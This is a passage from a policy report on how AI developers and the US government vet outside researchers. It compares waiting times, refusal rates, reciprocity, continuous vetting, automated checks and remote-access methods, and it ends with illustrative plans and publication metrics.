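Published processing times combine waits for outside records with waits for staff. The Office of Personnel Management found that the two together took up about 95 percent of a highest-tier investigation. If the same share applied to contractors' Top Secret cases, whose investigations averaged 97 days, people would be working on each case for about five days. Some of the 92 days of waiting would be worth keeping, because a record that arrives late can still contain something important, but the finding doesn't show how many.

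Adjudication is a clearer example. On average, it took about three times as long for contractors' Top Secret cases as for high-risk cases across the government. The averages aren't fully comparable, but adjudicators probably don't spend three times as long considering a contractor's case. Most of the difference is likely time spent waiting in a queue, which managers could remove without weakening the decision.

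The 2017 figures from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center allow a rough test of whether slower agencies refuse more people. The table leaves out three agencies with fewer than 30 open investigations each.

| Agency | First-time applicants refused | Days to finish the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 440 |
| 8 | 4.6% | 415 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 396 |
| 7 | 0.2% | 302 |
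| 6 | 0.2% | 214 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 212 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 329 |

The three agencies that refused the most people were also the slowest. This is some evidence that longer processes find more problems, but there are other explanations. An agency that uses polygraphs might refuse more applicants because of what they admit during the test, and take longer because examiners are scarce. The wait for an examiner would then contribute nothing to the extra refusals. Refusals can also take longer than approvals because applicants have a chance to respond.

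Long investigations were sometimes incomplete. In the same year, one agency judged 6.7 percent of investigations incomplete, and another found that 4.3 percent had inadequate content, a category that includes failing to resolve a known concern.

Queues may even reduce security. A spy paid by a foreign government can wait eight months, while an honest researcher with another offer may leave. Managers who need staff urgently may also be tempted to skip steps. ABC News' *ICE whistleblower alleged agency was shortcutting vetting process for new hires* (2026) reports that an official who oversaw the vetting of recruits at the US immigration enforcement agency alleged that it was skipping steps. Even if true, the allegation would not prove that a queue was the cause.

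### Which checks find the problems

No public US data appear to show how many adverse findings come from each check. ClearanceJobs lists the main reasons for denial as money problems, personal conduct (often lying on the form or to an investigator), foreign influence, drugs and crime, but gives no percentages. Automated searches can reveal many debts and convictions within days. Detecting lies and foreign ties is more likely to require an interview or a comparison of the form with other records.

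The best data on delay come from intelligence agencies' cases that took more than a year in 2017. Foreign influence was the most common single reason for delay, followed by finances, though about two-thirds of the cases involved several concerns. Investigators were therefore spending some of the time on real questions. The figures don't show how often the answers changed a decision, which an employer of researchers from abroad would need to know.

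The government has used evidence about individual checks before. In the 2000s it introduced a "phased" reinvestigation for people with Top Secret clearances. Investigators began with records and an interview with the person, and skipped some interviews with references and neighbours if nothing worrying turned up. Defense Department research had suggested that skipping these interviews would miss few serious problems. These people had already passed a full investigation, so the finding may not apply to new applicants.

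A developer could collect similar evidence by recording which check first raised each concern, how long that check took and whether it changed the decision. The developer should also choose checks that suit the threat. A credit report might identify someone vulnerable to bribery, but would probably not have revealed Ding's plans. Questions about outside jobs, company ownership and research funding would be more relevant, and false answers would give the developer clear grounds to end that person's access.

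### Comparing the harm prevented with the research lost

A designer choosing between two checks should compare the additional harm the longer one would prevent with the additional research it would lose. Suppose one in every 1,000 researchers approved by a one-week check intends to steal something, and a 45-day check would catch 20 percent of them. The longer check would then prevent one theft for every 5,000 researchers.

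With 12-month projects and 5 percent of applicants withdrawing each month, each group would lose 191 person-months of research to the longer check. Fifty groups would lose 9,550, or about 800 years of one researcher's work for each theft prevented. The actual loss would be smaller if researchers did other useful work in the meantime.

Losing 800 years to vetting for each theft prevented might be worthwhile to protect the weights of a developer's most capable model. It would be harder to justify for access through a logged interface, where a thief might get a few harmful answers at most. If a controlled interface would have stopped nine of every ten thefts anyway, the time lost for each additional theft prevented would rise to about 8,000 years. If one researcher in 100 were dishonest instead of one in 1,000, the original 800 years would fall to 80. Nobody has measured that share for outside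 researchers, so a designer should check whether the decision to vet changes across a wide range of guesses.

The designer should also ask how much of the longer check is spent waiting. If a case spent 30 of the 45 days waiting for a reviewer, the developer could hire enough reviewers to finish the same check in 15 days. The shorter check would catch the same people, and each group would lose about 41 person-months more than with a one-week check. The loss per theft prevented would then be about 170 years of research instead of 800.

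## Ways to shorten the wait

Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue without changing the vetting itself. Most other methods give up some security, and a method that suits one kind of model access may be dangerous for another.

### Starting before vetting ends

Preliminary determinations let people start work after the first checks. For high-risk cases in April to June 2026, they took 24 days on average, while the final decision was projected to take 146 days. The Performance Accountability Council reports that about 80 percent of people in federal vetting can start this way. However, only about half of agencies had answered its previous request for data, and it has limited ability to audit their answers.

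Many of these people have jobs very different from the one Carla Benning wants. Preliminary determinations rose sharply in April to June 2026, largely because the Department of Agriculture tripled its cases in Tier 1, the lowest tier, which covers jobs without classified access. The Department of Homeland Security also doubled its cases in Tier 5, which includes Top Secret clearances. Yet DiMolfetta found that about 250 prospective hires at CISA, which is part of that department, were still waiting in September.

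Thirteen agencies issued more than 144,000 favourable preliminary determinations in 2025, and the Performance Accountability Council estimated that each saved 132 days on average. This estimate is plausible, since subtracting the preliminary times from the end-to-end averages for summer 2025 gives a saving of about 97 days for moderate-risk cases and 195 for high-risk ones.

By the end of fiscal year 2028, agencies must make preliminary determinations within 45 days for most high-risk cases and 25 days for moderate-risk ones. The reported averages, 24 and 11 days, are already below both targets. Either the targets are easy to meet or the agencies that report are faster than the rest. Thirty agencies now say they can supply the data, up from two in fiscal year 2024, and they don't all measure the same way. The averages could get worse as slower agencies start reporting, even if nobody waits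 longer.

The security risk is that some people work for months before an investigator finds a problem. If the government eventually refused 1.5 percent of the 144,000, the usual rate for defence and contractor clearances, about 2,200 people would have started work and then had to leave. The true number is probably lower, because the first checks remove some of the people an adjudicator would refuse. An agency could measure the risk by counting the early starters it later refuses and recording what they had access to.

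Experts told LawAI that interim clearances can save several months, but that some agencies restrict interim staff so heavily that the clearance is of little use. If Benning started after 24 days but could not open the files she needed, the laboratory would still be short of a researcher even though she was being paid. Agencies should record the first day of useful access separately from the first day at work.

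Developers can reasonably let researchers start using a model before vetting is complete if access is through a logged interface, which the developer can close as soon as a slower check finds a problem. Anthropic already gives waiting applicants lower-tier access in this way, and other developers could do the same with unreleased models. Sharing weights early is a bad idea because the developer could not get them back.

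### Accepting vetting already done

Reciprocity saves the most time per person because the second organisation hardly checks at all. From April to June 2026, DCSA took up to two days to authorise a transfer within the Defense Department to a job at the same or a lower level of vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

Employees who move between agencies may wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept an active clearance, even one at a higher level than the new job requires, according to LawAI. Agencies interpret the same standards differently, particularly on past drug use, and some add their own reviews. One expert thought contractors' staff had even more trouble. RAND notes that an employer may have to start vetting again when someone changes agencies.

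Some of the delay comes from incomplete records. A record might show that an agency had judged someone safe to see secrets but not whether it had found their character suitable for federal employment, so the new agency had to do more work. In September 2025 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies they could base the suitability decision on the existing security decision. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is also combining vetting records in one repository. According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA had planned to include transfers by June 2026 but later said it expected to close the remaining gaps by September.

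An organisation that relies on another's vetting inherits any mistakes in it, along with information that may be several years old. It also needs to know if the other organisation withdraws its approval. Otherwise someone could lose access at one developer and keep it at another, much as some airport workers kept their badges after officials had raised doubts.

AI developers could fairly easily adopt reciprocity for checks on the person, accepting each other's results instead of repeating the checks. An evaluator who applies to three developers in turn, each with its own 45-day check, waits 135 days. If the second and third developers each accept the first check within two days, the wait falls to at most 49 days. The shared record would need to give the date, the checks performed and the access they were meant to support, since an ID check that justifies Defense Access would not justify access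 to weights.

Sharing refusals is riskier than sharing approvals. If one developer wrongly refuses a researcher and the others copy its decision, the researcher loses access to every leading model. Developers should therefore accept each other's approvals but make their own decisions about researchers whom others have refused.

### Watching people after they start

Continuous vetting keeps a person's record current, which makes it safer for one agency to accept another's clearance (reciprocity). It speeds up first checks only slightly, by freeing investigators from reinvestigations.

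DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problems three years earlier than the old system for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones. Three years is about right if the old system reinvestigated people every five years, since a problem that began at a random time would go unnoticed for two and a half years on average. Seven years looks high even if reinvestigations were every ten years, unless many of them were late.

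However, someone has to deal with the alerts. In *Personnel Vetting*, her testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, Czyz (2026) reports that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in April to June 2025. Contractors have complained about how DCSA handles alerts, and Jamison reports that the agency is collecting more information on how it manages and resolves them.

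A developer would have far fewer people to monitor than DCSA. DCSA's system produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every 100 people, so at that rate 200 outside researchers would produce about two a quarter. But a developer would mostly monitor what researchers ask the model, and safety research can look much like misuse. Someone testing whether a model will help build a weapon would trigger alerts every day. Reviewers could compare each alert with the approved project before suspending anyone, but they would need to understand the research.

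### Vetting people before they are needed

In November 2025, LawAI proposed a national reserve of pre-cleared AI experts drawn from the staff of companies, universities and nonprofits. Members would train together, perhaps twice a year, and in a crisis would serve as special government employees for up to 130 days a year. The reserve would complete hiring as well as security clearance in advance, because even the fast federal hiring routes that LawAI examined routinely take three to six months.

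Clearing people early need not weaken the check, and it lets them start without waiting when they are urgently needed. The direct cost is modest. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost at least $1 million. If only one in five served, that would be at least $25,000 for each person who did, not counting training, pay and the staff to run the programme.

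Recruiting reservists may be harder than paying for their clearances. Federal pay is far below what AI companies offer, so LawAI suggests encouraging employers to make up the difference. Reservists with shares in an AI company could have a conflict of interest, and few would sell their shares for a few weeks of public service. Their employers might also need them most during the same crisis the government called them up for. Several researchers at leading companies told LawAI they would be less likely to join if Homeland Security ran the programme.

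The reserve would also exclude non-citizens and probably many people who had used illegal drugs in the past year, because agencies often treat recent drug use as disqualifying. LawAI recommends more consistent drug rules and waivers for people with essential skills, but leaves the citizenship rule to future research.

Some experts will not have been vetted before a crisis, so LawAI also recommends a fast track that moves AI experts to the front of the queue. This would delay other applicants only slightly if few people used it. The government completed about 34,000 high-risk cases from July to September 2025, a rate of roughly 136,000 a year. If 500 AI experts each waited 100 days less and their cases took the usual amount of work, everyone else would wait about nine hours longer on average. The benefit would disappear if every agency declared its own recruits urgent.

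The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, is preparing to test a faster way for start-ups to get security clearances. Vincent (2026) reported the plan in September, before the office had invited bids, in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*.

A developer could build its own small reserve of evaluators by vetting them before it has a model for them to test. It could confirm at any time of year who they are, where they work and whom they answer to, then approve each project when it comes up. Vetting could therefore begin even for a fellow who may not have chosen a project yet. Unlike a federal reserve of evaluators, the developer's could include non-citizens, unless the government prohibited it.

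### Automated checks

A software service called eVetting approves simple vetting cases for the US government without manual review. In 2025 it made more than 102,000 favourable adjudications for 34 agencies, and the Performance Accountability Council estimated that this saved 4.2 million days.

That saving works out at 41 days per case, slightly more than the average adjudication took that summer (37 days for moderate-risk cases and 40 for high-risk ones). The council seems to have assumed that these cases would otherwise have waited as long as an average case. If reviewers already finished simple cases faster than average, the real saving was smaller. Researchers with foreign relatives or long periods abroad would probably benefit least, because their cases are less likely to be simple. They could still gain if adjudicators then had more time for their cases.

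DCSA has made larger claims for AI. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was using AI to make very small decisions and pass them up to a human. "Months to hours" can describe only parts of the process, since the average high-risk investigation still took 82 days in the quarter when the article appeared. In its plan for the next two years, DCSA (2026) promises that people "will own every trust decision". It aims to have at least ten AI projects in regular use by March 2027, with measurable savings in time or money. It also plans to make virtual interviews the default.

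These promises need a date and a measurement because the government has made similar ones before. In April 2019 the programme building the National Background Investigation Services, the new federal vetting system, planned to launch its first AI algorithm to speed up clearance reviews (McDaniel, 2019, *Federal Agency to Use AI to Improve Security Clearance Process*). The Defense Department had expected to finish the system that year, but now expects to finish it in fiscal year 2027.

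Czyz told Congress that by the end of fiscal year 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it was meant to replace, and projected another $2.2 billion through 2031. GAO considered the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. DCSA had not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, or measured the risk of delay. Officials replied that these methods didn't suit the way they develop software. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the government postponed at least 46 percent of the reform milestones that depend on the system.

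A developer should speed up vetting without waiting for a large new computer system. AI models can now read an application, compare it with the applicant's publication record and list questions for the reviewer. A small developer could start with a shared database and an existing model.

Screening applicants with AI carries a serious risk of mistaken identity. Graham (2026), in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*, reported that the US Transportation Department uses AI to look for links between research grant applicants and foreign adversaries. Thousands of researchers share common Chinese names, so software could easily attribute one person's employer or co-authors to another. An applicant rejected because of such an error might never find out why.

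Software could approve simple applications and refer the rest to reviewers, but it should never refuse one. If it approved 450 of 500 applications, reviewers would have 50 left to read. Someone who learned the software's rules could design an application to pass, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the approvals.

### Approval through trusted institutions

A developer with few reviewers could let other organisations do some of the vetting. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that universities, government bodies and civil society groups approve researchers on a developer's behalf. Each institution would be responsible for misuse by the researchers it approved, and would use its own access keys so that the developer could trace misuse back to it. Longpre and colleagues cite a similar arrangement in which the University of Michigan acts as the intermediary for research on Meta's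 user data.

The time saved would depend on how many researchers each institution approved. If a developer spent 45 days checking a university and the university then approved each researcher in two days, the first researcher would wait 47 days and each later one would wait two. Nobody has published such figures for an AI developer. Universities know more than a developer does about whether an applicant works there and what they study, but they are not necessarily better at detecting a spy, and they may hesitate to refuse a valued colleague.

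Making institutions responsible for misuse gives them a reason to be careful, but it may also slow them down. A university that feared losing access for its whole staff could send all applications through its lawyers, and the developer might be able to review them faster itself. Penalties should therefore depend on whether the institution followed the agreed checks, since even a careful one will occasionally approve the wrong person.

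Longpre and colleagues recognise that the scheme would do little good if companies chose only a few partners or excluded their critics. They suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, could help choose the partners. Researchers without an institution would need a nonprofit willing to approve them.

If a company won't delegate approvals, Longpre and colleagues recommend prompt independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process. They also want companies to promise not to block research on the grounds that it might harm their interests. They were writing about models already on sale, and their recommendations suit access through an interface better than access to weights, which a developer could not revoke by cancelling a key.

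### Letting researchers study a model without holding it

A developer can also reduce how much it has to trust the researcher. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has built software that lets a researcher send questions or code to a model's owner, who approves them and returns only the results. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials.

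In the first, researchers studied whether the video site Dailymotion promoted sexually suggestive videos. The company gave them mock data to write their code with, then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. The researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the real data, they and the company avoided an extensive legal review, which can take longer than a security check.

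The second trial tested an AI model from Anthropic on biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). The model and the questions both went into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can prove which code it has run. The institute could not see the model's weights, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

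However, the trial used GPT-2, a small 2019 model whose weights anyone can download, and public biology questions. It showed that the two organisations could agree on the rules and enforce them. Beers and Toner acknowledge that the largest models would require significant engineering work. They also argue that companies can no longer use security as a conclusive excuse to refuse outside researchers. That seems premature, because the only AI company trial they describe used a public model.

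Remote access can also replace one long wait with many short ones. Suppose a study of a model's internal activity needs 60 experiments, each designed after the previous one finishes. If the model's developer takes one working day to approve each experiment, the approvals take 12 weeks, nearly twice as long as a 45-day check. Remote access works best when a researcher can write most of the code in advance. For exploratory work, the developer could approve a set of permitted operations once and let the researcher combine them freely.

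With remote access, the owner can still refuse any question it dislikes. Beers and Toner suggest that governments could require companies to cooperate with important research, as a proposed US law would do for social media. Remote access also doesn't stop a researcher from misusing the answers, so the developer may still need to check who is asking.

Defence contractors already share secure facilities. Small companies and universities can do secret and top-secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own, as NISPPAC heard in March 2026. This saves them the cost of the facility, but their staff still need clearances.

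### Choosing a method for three projects

The right combination depends on how long the project lasts and what the researcher could take. The table compares a single 45-day check with a plan that uses the methods above. All the times are illustrative.

| Project | Length | Days of access after a 45-day check | Days of access under the combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month fellowship | 82 days | 30 | 68 |
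| Evaluation before release | 21 days | 0 | 21 |
| Study of model weights | 730 days | 685 | 685, with useful work during the other 45 |

Suppose Benning joins an 82-day fellowship to test a restricted model with fewer safeguards. She needs a week to choose a project, so a check that covers both her and the project can't start until then. If the check takes 45 days, she has 30 days left to use the model. Under the combined plan, the developer checks Benning herself as soon as the fellowship accepts her, and the fellowship confirms her identity and affiliation. OpenAI gives its fellows 51 days' notice, which would be long enough for this check. Once she chooses a project, the developer reviews it for a week while she works on the public model. She then has 68 days with the restricted model, which she uses through a logged interface that the developer can close.

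Pre-release evaluation leaves no time for vetting, so all vetting has to happen earlier. The developer approves an organisation and, say, ten named evaluators for work that needs four, so one illness or resignation doesn't cause a delay. The developer and the organisation also sign the contract in advance. If the organisation needs someone new, the developer accepts a recent check by another developer, or the newcomer writes tests without access to the model. New organisations should be able to apply all year, since otherwise the same few evaluators would evaluate every model.

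The developer should finish the whole check before giving researchers any access to study its weights. The 45 days are only 6 percent of a two-year project, and the team can spend them building tools on open-weight models. A 90-day check would still take only 12 percent, but the extra time would be worthwhile only if investigators used it to look into something. A person should make the final decision. The researchers should then work on the developer's servers, with limits on what they can copy, because a full check can still miss someone. Funders should wait for the decision before committing the whole grant, in case the developer refuses a member of the team.

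### What a scheme should publish

An applicant can't plan around a target that the developer may not meet. A scheme should publish the following at least once a year, separately for each level of access:

- **Waiting time.** The median and the 90th percentile, from the first request to the first day of useful access. The scheme should also show how much of the wait came from vetting, contracts, technical setup and the applicant's own delays.
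- **Withdrawals.** The number of people who withdrew within a fixed period, the stage they had reached and whether anyone had raised a security concern.
- **Refusals.** The number of refusals and the general reasons, with security concerns separate from a lack of capacity or a project the developer did not want to support. Applications that never received an answer need their own line.
- **Appeals.** How many people appealed, how long the appeals took and how many succeeded.
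- **Early access.** How many people started before the full check ended, and how many of them the developer later refused.

A scheme can often calculate the median and 90th percentile waits while some cases are still open, but it can't calculate the average for all applicants until every case is closed. Suppose nine of ten applicants waited 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 14, 21 and 60 days, and the tenth is still waiting after 90. The median is 8.5 days, and nine in ten had an answer within 60 days. The average of the nine finished cases is about 14 days, but that leaves out the longest wait.

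Someone outside the vetting team should recalculate the figures from the case records, which is how GAO caught the errors in US clearance data. A small scheme may need to combine figures from several years or developers so that readers can't identify the one person it refused.

The US government does not yet publish all of this. DCSA plans to release a customer-satisfaction dashboard by March 2027. A survey of people going through vetting could reveal why some of them give up. Its date has moved from September to December 2027, according to the Performance Accountability Council.
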